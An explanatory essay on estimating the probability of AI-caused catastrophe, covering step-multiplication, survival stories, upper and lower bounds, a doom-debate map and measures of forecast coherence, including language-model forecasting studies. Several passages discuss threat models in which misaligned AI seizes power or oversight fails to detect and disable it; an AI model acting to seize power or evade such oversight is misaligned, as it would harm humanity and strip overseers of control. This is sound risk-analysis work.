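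Forecasters can avoid multiplying a long chain of probabilities by estimating an event's probability under different assumptions and averaging the answers. In the experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. They gave some probabilities directly and others under different assumptions about a related event, and the researchers combined the conditional answers. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when students took the questionnaire again. By the law of total probability, the combined answer is a weighted average, so if one conditional answer is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel. In a long product, one answer that is ten times too low makes the result ten times too low unless an error in the opposite direction offsets it.

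Researchers have collected little evidence on whether splitting a forecast into parts makes it more accurate. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared split forecasts with a control group. Several of those studies concerned sales figures and other time series, which people split into trends and seasonal effects. Lawrence and colleagues warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people.

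Some researchers have run the comparison on language models instead of people, because models can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. The blogger niplav (2024) gave GPT-4 a hundred questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were resolved after its training ended. niplav used one prompt to get a probability directly and another to have the model list necessary conditions, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply. Multiplying did much better, with an average log score of −0.206 against −0.439, where zero is perfect. This surprised niplav, who had put a 75% chance on the opposite result.

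The test favored multiplication, though, because the first prompt forbade any explanation, so GPT-4 could reason in writing only when it was splitting the question. niplav suspects that multiplying does push estimates too low, but that thinking harder more than makes up for it. However, if most of the hundred questions resolved "no", as is common on forecasting sites, a method that lowers every estimate would score better without any insight into the questions. In that case, multiplying the steps of a catastrophe would lower the estimate, perhaps without making it more accurate.

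A larger comparison, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. Compared with a plain request for a probability, telling the models to split the event into parts worsened their Brier scores by 0.007, while telling them to split the period into shorter ones improved the scores by 0.008. Neither difference was statistically significant. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way, starting from a prior and updating it, clearly worsened the scores, by 0.03.

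These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the 100 short-run questions include few events with a probability below 1%. Still, the results are evidence against any claim that multiplying steps reliably improves a forecast or reliably ruins it. They are consistent with what Wright and colleagues found in people.

A forecaster can also use steps without multiplying them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs one AI agent to write up to five subquestions, which other agents answer without being told the main question. The first agent then reads their answers and forecasts the main event, giving the answers whatever weight it chooses. This deals with the motivated sceptic, because agents who do not know the main question cannot adjust their answers to support a conclusion about it. A human panel could do the same by giving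 the steps to specialists who never see the full scenario, though they would probably guess a subject as well known as AI takeover. The drawback is that the final number no longer follows from the steps, so a reader who disputes it cannot trace the disagreement to a particular step.

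## Estimating the chance of survival instead

Carlsmith listed what has to go wrong before AI ruins humanity's future. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), list what could go right. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false. They sort the ways this could happen into four survival stories:

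- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these systems have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Destruction here means extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. It happens only if all four stories fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of each story in turn, the chain rule gives

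P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T and C and A).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. Each probability assumes that the earlier stories failed, so no future is counted twice. For example, a future in which humanity bans research that would have failed anyway counts only as a technical plateau.

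The table shows their examples. The middle columns give each story's chance of success if the earlier ones fail.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
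| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a gap in the chance of survival, where the two estimates differ by a factor of only 2.9.

They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance needs to give alignment and oversight a combined 75% to get the risk down to 5%. They call these strong attitudes, but no single story has to be very likely. Two stories with a 50% chance each give a combined 75%, and a forecaster who gives each of the four stories 53% gets a risk just below 5%.

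They do raise serious difficulties for each story. For example, a ban would have to hold worldwide for thousands of years, and small failures of oversight would add up. In a commentary on the paper, Rory Svarc considers what such arguments must show to make the strong optimist's position unreasonable. Even if the arguments succeed, a forecaster can lower the probability of each story from 90% to 80% and still get a risk of only 0.16%.

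### Destruction is still a product

In Harms's example of surviving superintelligence for a hundred years, the chance of survival was a product and came out low. In this calculation, humanity survives if any one story succeeds, so the chance of destruction is the product of the chances that each story fails. The multiple-stage objection to Carlsmith's calculation therefore applies here too. Someone who thinks destruction is 90% likely must give each of the four failures a probability of about 97%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for any failure can't get a risk higher than the pessimist's 66%, and each story added to the list lowers that maximum.

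Forecasters may also forget to account for the earlier failures. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, imagines someone who knows nothing about the four stories and gives each a 50% chance. Some oversight methods use aligned AI systems to watch the others, so they are unavailable if alignment has failed. If those methods account for half of oversight's chance of success, that chance falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi also excludes methods that amount to banning the research, which raises the risk to 10.4%. The formula already assumes that the earlier stories failed, so it isn't at fault. The example shows that 50% is not a neutral answer for someone who has no information.

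The stories also have to be separate ways of surviving. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, worked through eleven claims that the AI commentator Liron Shapira had collected from people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity. Robins gave a 20% chance to the claim that people can find a way to align AI much smarter than themselves, and 80% to the claim that solving this problem would bring peace. The second claim matters only if the first is true, so together they give a 16% chance of survival and an 84% chance of failure. If Robins had treated them as separate survival stories, he would have multiplied failure probabilities of 80% and 20% to get a 16% chance of failure, about a fifth of the correct figure. His total of 42% shows that he avoided this mistake.

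Robins gave the 42% a weight of 40% and superforecasters' median estimate a weight of 60%. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his final answer was the 17.42% in his title. A year earlier he had calculated 37.5% from the same claims and cut it to 3.38%. His final answer rose fivefold mainly because he trusted the calculation more, not because he found the survival stories much less convincing.

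### Missing survival stories

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, another commentary on the paper, Leonard Dung objects that the list may be incomplete. He describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity might survive there for the same reason that no individual has yet destroyed it, which is that nobody is powerful enough alone and large groups are hard to organise for such a purpose. Cappelen and colleagues had classed this world as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that people in it may not be overseeing anything, and that the arguments against oversight do not directly apply.

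The calculated risk is too high if the list omits a survival story, whereas a calculation based on routes to disaster gives too low a risk if it omits a route. Dung therefore treats the survival-story result as an upper bound on the risk and the result of a calculation like Carlsmith's as a lower bound. A forecaster who does both calculations gets a range. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the calculations contains an error.

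In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the worlds with many AIs as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. If the fifth story has a 20% chance of success after the other four fail, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 5%. But they doubt that missing stories make their estimates much too high. They compare the problem to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the reasons he might not: illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter. They say it would be bizarre if he stayed away for a reason not on the list.

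The analogy depends on experience. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, also uses a party as an example, where making a list works because the host has been to plenty of parties. The post warns against ruling out every possibility one can think of and concluding that none remain. Its main forecasting example is doubtful, though. It describes superforecasters as dismissing extinction by AI after considering only pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, but a participant in the forecasting tournament replied that most had failed to see how AI could become powerful enough. The point about experience still holds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* examines the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and finds that forecasters can't use any of them to determine whether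 people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The reply also measures the wrong thing, because a list can cover almost every future in which humanity survives and still greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the moderate optimist has missed stories that would save humanity half the time when the four on the list fail. The risk should then be 3.1%, half the original estimate, even though the list covers 97% of the futures in which humanity survives. The pessimist's estimate is less fragile, because the list would have to miss about half of those futures for the risk to be halved. So the party analogy is a better defence of a high estimate than of a low one.

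### The "other" category

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone worried about missing stories could add "other survival stories" to the list. This makes the list logically complete, but Dung points out that a forecaster can't judge the probability of futures they have never thought of. Broadening a named category has the same problem. If "oversight" is defined to include worlds with many competing AIs, but the forecaster pictures only engineers with a shutdown button, the estimate will leave those worlds out. People who saw a fault tree with missing branches also failed to account for what was missing, even though the machine was familiar.

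Grossi argues that no probability for the "other" category is defensible. Giving it a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If the forecaster then discovers that the category contains four stories and gives each of them 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the risk of destruction a specific number, or even a range, without some assumption about what "other" contains.

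That goes too far, because the risk drops to 0.39% only when the forecaster raises the category's chance of success from 50% to 94% just because it turned out to have four parts. A forecaster who had already allowed for several unknown stories would have no reason to do this. The category can only lower the risk, whatever it contains, so 6.25% remains an upper bound if the other estimates are sound. The forecaster still has little basis for choosing a number below that. It would partly help to have several people write lists independently and compare them. If each new list adds a plausible story, "other" deserves more weight than if the lists keep repeating the same four.

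### Adding up the routes to disaster

People who think that AI will probably destroy humanity often argue that it could do so in many ways. This is a disjunctive argument, meaning that any one of the routes is enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 65%. Humanity has to avoid all ten to survive, so the chance of survival is now the product of the chances of avoiding each one, and people who are reluctant to give extreme probabilities will overstate the risk. Someone who never gives a route less than 5% will get a total risk of at least 40% from ten of them, even if most are far-fetched.

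In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that avoiding them requires a "treacherous and narrow course". On this view, small doubts compound quickly. If humanity must clear ten hurdles and has a 79% chance at each, ruin is about 90% likely. Carlsmith's critics could fairly ask whether humanity would still have only a 79% chance at the tenth hurdle after clearing the first nine.

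The 65% also depends on the ten routes being independent. Suppose, as in the earlier example of four safeguards, that AI companies are equally likely to be all careful or all careless. If each route has a 1% chance of causing disaster when they are careful and 19% when they are careless, its overall chance is still 10%. But the chance of at least one disaster falls to 49%, because the disasters now tend to occur in the same futures. In the safeguards example, the shared cause made disaster more likely because all four safeguards had to fail for it to happen.

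Simply adding the probabilities counts any overlaps twice, as it would with the Delphi study's categories of AI risk. The ten routes would sum to 100%, though the true total could be as low as 10%. Dung solves this by making the probabilities conditional, as Cappelen and colleagues do for survival. The forecaster estimates the chance of the first route, then the chance that the second happens without the first, then the chance that the third happens without either, and so on. These probabilities can be added without counting overlaps twice, but people may find them hard to judge because each one requires setting aside all the earlier routes.

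### When the two bounds conflict

Dung's bounds allow for gaps in the lists but not for bad estimates of the listed items. In Grossi's example, if oversight really has a 25% chance of succeeding after alignment fails, a forecaster who gives it 50% gets an "upper bound" of 6.25% when the risk from the four stories is 9.4%. Similarly, overestimating the probability of the listed routes to disaster can push the "lower bound" above the true risk. The inputs to each estimate may also be incomplete. As *It's dangerous to calculate p doom alone take this* explains, someone who breaks a claim into its inputs may forget requirements, which makes the claim look too likely, or alternative paths, which makes it look too unlikely.

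Each survival story must also guarantee survival. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over an AI race without building extremely powerful AI. The technical plateau could hold in that future, yet people could still die because of AI. Their upper bound therefore covers only destruction by extremely powerful AI, not every disaster AI contributes to. Leaving out scenarios is less of a problem for the lower bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could permanently lose control over their future through gradual institutional change. A list of sudden disasters would miss this, but its total probability would still be a valid lower bound.

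Both bounds must refer to the same event and period. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% therefore don't form a narrow range, because Carlsmith's figure only covers the period up to 2070 and the other covers thousands of years.

An invented forecaster shows how the test works. The event is that, within 30 years, AI causes human extinction or permanently deprives people of control over their lives. The forecaster gives the four survival stories chances of 40%, 30%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones failed. The upper bound is

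0.60 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 8.4%.

On another day, the forecaster estimates three routes to disaster and tries to leave out any overlap. The forecaster gives 6% to misaligned AI seizing power, 3% to people using obedient AI to kill or enslave everyone else, and 3% to a gradual loss of control. These add up to a lower bound of 12%, which is higher than the upper bound.

The analyst can't tell from the conflict where the error is, so they ask how the forecaster understood each question. The forecaster had counted every AI that obeys its owners as aligned, even if the owners use it to enslave humanity. Excluding those futures lowers the estimated chance that alignment succeeds from 60% to 45% and raises the upper bound to 11.6%. The forecaster also realises that two of the three percentage points for gradual loss of control came from futures in which an AI eventually seizes power, which the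 first route already covered. Removing them reduces the lower bound to 10%, so the two bounds no longer conflict.

This test is informative only when the two bounds conflict. A forecaster with a lower bound of 1% and an upper bound of 60% will pass it however poor the estimates are.

### A map of the debate

Instead of listing ways to survive or ways to die, a forecaster can sort all possible futures into groups and judge the risk in each. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, published an online tool that does this. Its users choose an event and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years. A tree then divides the futures at four points:

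1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely?
2. If so, does most of the danger come from one AI or from several?
3. If from one, does that AI have an internal model of the danger? (An automated missile-detection system might not.)
4. If it has one, does it expect the danger to occur?

This creates a partition of five kinds of future. The user estimates how likely each kind is and how likely the catastrophe is within it, and the law of total probability gives the overall risk. The forecaster from the last example might fill it in like this:

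| Kind of future | Chance of this future | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not add to the danger | 30% | 1% | 0.30% |
| Several AIs | 35% | 10% | 3.50% |
| One AI, no model of the danger | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| One AI that has a model but does not expect the danger | 14% | 10% | 1.40% |
| One AI that expects the danger | 14% | 40% | 5.60% |
| **Total** | 100% | – | 11.15% |

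The four rows in which AI adds to the danger sum to 10.85%, which falls between the corrected bounds.

The total is a weighted average, so splitting one kind of future into two does not automatically change it. Adding survival stories to a product, however, lowers the risk, and adding routes to a sum raises it. Partition dependence can still affect the answers. The tool's reset button sets every value to 50%, which makes the overall risk 50%, and users who start there and adjust too little will overestimate the risk.

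The tool also shows which disagreements matter. In one of the group's examples, two people put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 15% if the danger comes from several AIs. If each adopted the other's figure, the first person's overall risk would rise by 2.2 percentage points and the second's would fall by 2.4. This implies that they give such futures chances of 44% and 48%, so a 5-point change in this estimate changes the total by less than half as much.

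While drawing the tree, Herrington and colleagues noticed a danger they had barely considered, that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause a catastrophe by mistake. They now think this is significantly more likely than they did before. Forecasters could easily miss it in a survival-story calculation too, because they might count an AI with good intentions as a success for alignment without asking whether it could make such a mistake. This supports Dung's point that forecasters have to think of a scenario, even one that was always logically possible, before they can give it proper weight.

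The group wanted a structure that people could use whatever they believed about AI, which limited the questions it could include. Commenters on the post wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will ban dangerous research. One thought the last two divisions in the tree were irrelevant to forecasting the risk. A forecaster who thinks a ban is humanity's best hope has to include it in the chances of catastrophe, where others can't see how much it contributed.

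The divisions are also hard to check against events. Herrington and colleagues admit that they have argued among themselves about when a future counts as AI-driven. Their rough test is whether AI adds to existential risk overall or reduces it, for instance by helping with climate change. After 30 years without a catastrophe, people could still disagree about which kind of future they had lived in.

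## Measuring how incoherent a set of forecasts is

An analyst needs to know how badly an expert's answers conflict, if only to decide which expert to call back first. The easiest measure is the size of each gap. The hypothetical pandemic expert gave a human-caused pandemic a 2% chance and its absence 99%. These sum to 101%, so the gap is one percentage point. The same expert gave a pandemic of any origin 1.5%, which is half a point too low because it should be at least as likely as a human-caused one.

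If an expert's probabilities for catastrophe and survival sum to 110%, the total doesn't show which of them is too high. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 language models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 invented scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. For 14 models, the two answers summed to more than 100% on average, by 4 to 17 points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they fell short by 5 and 8 points. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism. But their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so overstating the chance of failure raises it as much as overstating the chance of success. A model that always answered 80% for success and 20% for failure would score zero, even if 80% was far too high.

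Some of any gap may be noise, since people and models often answer the same question slightly differently each time. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) allowed for this by asking every question twice. It tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, by asking how likely it was that a label applied to a passage and, separately, that it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what the variation between repeats would produce, so most of Jev's incoherence was systematic. Catastrophe surveys rarely ask anything twice, so their analysts usually can't make this comparison.

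### The largest guaranteed profit

Adding up separate gaps works badly for a long questionnaire, because one careless answer can break several rules and count several times. Andrews and Sarkar instead calculate the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. This measure takes all the rules into account at once.

The analyst first lists the finest outcomes that the questions can distinguish, such as "an outbreak but no emergency". The next step is a table with a row for each event and a column for each outcome. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it does not. Write Mᵢⱼ for the entry for event i and outcome j, and pᵢ for the forecaster's probability of event i. The bookmaker bets an amount bᵢ on each event at the forecaster's odds, where a negative amount is a bet against it. If outcome j occurs, the bookmaker's profit is

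b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The bookmaker chooses the bets that maximise this profit in the worst outcome. The absolute values of the bets may add up to at most 1, because without a limit, doubling every bet would double the profit. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and the constraints are all linear, so standard software can solve it. The maximum worst-case profit is zero if the forecasts are coherent and positive if they are not.

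In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833.

| Event | Model's probability | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Bet |
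|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| **Bookmaker's profit** | | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | |

The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays exactly what the bookmaker owes on the sold one. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bookmaker keeps the 0.0111 difference either way.

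The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising the forecasts for the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each, and lowering the forecast for the wide one by 0.0111, gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. Every coherent set changes at least one forecast by 0.0111 or more.

This equality holds for any set of forecasts. The proof treats the calculation as a game in which the bookmaker chooses the bets and an opponent then chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes to minimize the bookmaker's expected profit. That minimum equals the profit in the worst outcome, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent chooses first. The bookmaker then sees the distribution and does best by betting everything on the event whose probability under it differs most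 from the forecaster's answer. The profit is that difference, so the opponent picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces the result to work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

If a set of forecasts scores zero, no further test of the same answers could find a contradiction, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. The difficulty is the size of the table, which can have about a million columns for twenty events. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Scenarios split into successive steps, like Carlsmith's, avoid this problem because they have few possible outcomes.

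For the pandemic expert, the analyst multiplies the step probabilities to get the chance of reaching each step, which the program needs as input. The lowest price for a human-caused pandemic is the 0.6% that the steps imply, and the highest is the direct estimate of 2%. A bookmaker can bet half a unit each way and keep 0.007 units. This is less than the profit in the stock example, although the expert's direct estimate is more than three times the implied one.

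### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar ran this calculation on 15 language models, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and was asked about the next day's return. The four ranges in the table can be combined into 14 events, and the models gave a probability for each one in a separate session. Across all its variations, the study collected 365,100 answers.

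The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. A guaranteed profit of 0.2 means the model would have to change at least one answer by 20 percentage points to become coherent. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with the correlation of 0.91 mentioned earlier. Part of this agreement is automatic, because Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence and accuracy on the same answers, and any incoherent set scores worse than some coherent one. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

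Questions about combinations of events made the models less coherent. Adding 16 questions about how two stocks would move together raised GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than its score on the original task. Because extra questions can't lower this measure, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed in how closely the questions were linked. In the more closely linked sets, the joint questions covered every way that one of the single events could happen. The profit in these sets was 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days. When a catastrophe survey asks about a scenario and all its steps, its questions are linked in much the same way.

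GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when each question appeared with its complement, and almost perfectly coherent when all 14 questions appeared together. It became less coherent when the prompt included a headline about the company, or even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning. Incoherence increased most, about tenfold, when the prompt included an expression of optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling presumably pulls the answers for both an event and its complement towards 70%. Averaging five answers to each question helped only slightly, since 95% of the answers were the same every time.

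The method also works on forecasts that nobody can score yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day. A longer and more complicated prompt may explain some of the increase.

### Ten rules and how well they predict accuracy

Earlier work by Paleka and colleagues checks one rule at a time. They generated groups of related questions and put them to about a dozen forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions came from prediction platforms, and a model wrote others from news articles. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between breaking a rule and having a bad Brier score, so a high number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

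| Rule | What it requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one event get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the Fréchet bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 |
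| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | The chain rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| **All ten** | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two chain-rule checks did best, which is encouraging for comparing a whole scenario with its steps. Complements, the easiest check, were a poor guide on the news questions. But these correlations come from very few forecasters and depend on the measure of incoherence. With a second measure, based on how much a forecaster's answers would vary if they came from random samples, the correlation for expected evidence on platform questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77.

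Models that forecast better also tend to do better at other tasks. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a college-level knowledge exam and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The ten rules together predicted the Brier scores only slightly better than this exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting.

The table uses their arbitrage measure, which differs from the linear program in how it prices bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it does not. For an event with probability a and a complement with probability b, the largest guaranteed profit is

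−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues treat as the limit for passing. The total of 1% and 89% is also ten points away from 100%, but these answers give 0.057 because the same gap matters more near zero.

Paleka and colleagues then tried replacing a model's forecasts with the consistent prices that the trader would set. They tried this with three rules: negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. GPT-4o mini's forecasts became more consistent on these rules, but not reliably on the others. They did not become reliably more accurate either, which is not surprising, because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything obeys all three rules.

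### Contradictions that survive rewording

Models from late 2026 are much better at the simple checks. *Latent Coherence* tested seven of them on a harder task that required them to infer something the text did not state. In one version, a model read several news sources' track records and their conflicting reports on whether a factory would close. In separate sessions, it estimated the chance of closure, the chance that one of the sources was careful, the chance of closure if that source was careful, and the chance of closure if it was careless. By the law of total probability, the last three estimates determine the first.

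Each question in a subset appeared in three wordings, to separate lasting contradictions from unstable answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Many of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning made no clear difference to any model's coherence.

Because these questions have exact answers, we can check which of two conflicting estimates was wrong. The direct estimate was wrong more often for Gemini, and the recomposed estimate was wrong more often for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Across all the questions, the recomposed estimate was closer to the truth 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. If people are similar, an analyst who estimates 15% for the whole scenario but gets 0.41% from its steps has no general reason to prefer either number.

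Larger gaps between two estimates of the same probability tended to come with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.62 within each model. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The gap is therefore useful for deciding which answers to re-examine, but the correlation is weaker evidence that coherent forecasters know more.

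Forecasts can also follow the rules of probability and still make no sense together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of a forecaster who puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and 7% on Russia invading Austria. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

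FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had a model look for such oddities in nine agents' forecasts and revise them. Agents whose forecasts needed less revision tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 on 1,430 questions. But the reviewing model has to use its own knowledge of the world to decide what is odd, so an agent can score well by agreeing with a good forecaster rather than by making forecasts that are consistent with each other.

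### Does coherence signal accuracy in people?

The best evidence comes from a study of poker probabilities by Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*. They asked 82 people from an online panel and 186 poker players from a forum for professionals about the first three shared cards in Texas hold'em. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 deals would produce cards of one suit, two suits or three suits. These answers should sum to 1,000. Similar questions covered pairs and runs of cards, and participants also answered the same problems with coloured balls in place of cards.

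Zhu and colleagues always compared coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another, because using the same questions for both could link the two automatically. In each group they made 30 comparisons. The more coherent people were significantly more accurate in 25 of them among novices, 16 among occasional players and 27 among forum players, and were never significantly less accurate. The forum players were more coherent and more accurate overall, but the link also held among people who had never played. Zhu and colleagues suspect the link comes from general ability or effort, because someone who thinks of more possible deals will give answers that are both more consistent and closer to the truth.

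Earlier studies had mostly found no link between coherence and accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed economists about a test for prostate cancer. Those whose answers about the test were consistent had, if anything, less accurate beliefs about the risk of the disease. Zhu and colleagues reply that the survey asked too few questions. In their simulations, a study of that design would detect a real link only about a fifth of the time. The simulations are based on their own theory of how people estimate probabilities, so they show only that a link could exist despite the null result. Another study found that more expert doctors judged heart risks more accurately but were no more coherent.

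Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review the research on professionals, which is mixed. Restaurant managers contradicted themselves about why restaurants fail, and physicians confused the chance of cancer given a positive test with the chance of a positive test given cancer. Self-rated snooker experts were more coherent than novices on one kind of question. Like the earlier experiment on recomposed estimates, the snooker study found no relation between coherence and calibration, but neither study tested professionals. Wright and colleagues compare a coherent forecaster to a metre rule that is really 99 cm long, which gives the same wrong answer every time. They still recommend coherence when the outcomes are too far in the future to check, because the analyst then has no other basis for judging the forecasts.

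Tests of general skill give stronger results. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, wrote a questionnaire on the rules of probability and gave it to participants in three forecasting tournaments. High scorers were more accurate, and scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, includes coherence tasks in a one-hour battery that explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy, though the coherence tasks account for only part of that figure. Such results are the main reason for giving coherent experts more weight in an average, but researchers could check the answers in these tournaments, as they could in the card game.

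### Rare catastrophes

Coherence measures can almost ignore contradictions about very unlikely events. AI Expert #10, one of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the whole scenario 0.1%, 20 times the 0.005% obtained by multiplying the steps. Yet the guaranteed profit from betting against these forecasts is only 0.0005, a quarter of the average for the most coherent model in the stock study. Paleka and colleagues' measure is stricter near zero but can also miss large conflicts. If someone gives a catastrophe 1% and its complement 99.99%, the second figure implies a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, a hundredth of the first, but the pair passes with a score of 0.008.

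Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are better suited to the problem because a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. But *Latent Coherence* counts every answer below 1% as 1%, which would erase the hundredfold conflict. This cut-off does little harm in that study, whose questions have true answers between 10% and 90%. A catastrophe survey needs log-odds without the cut-off, and a separate rule for answers of exactly zero, which make the gap infinite.

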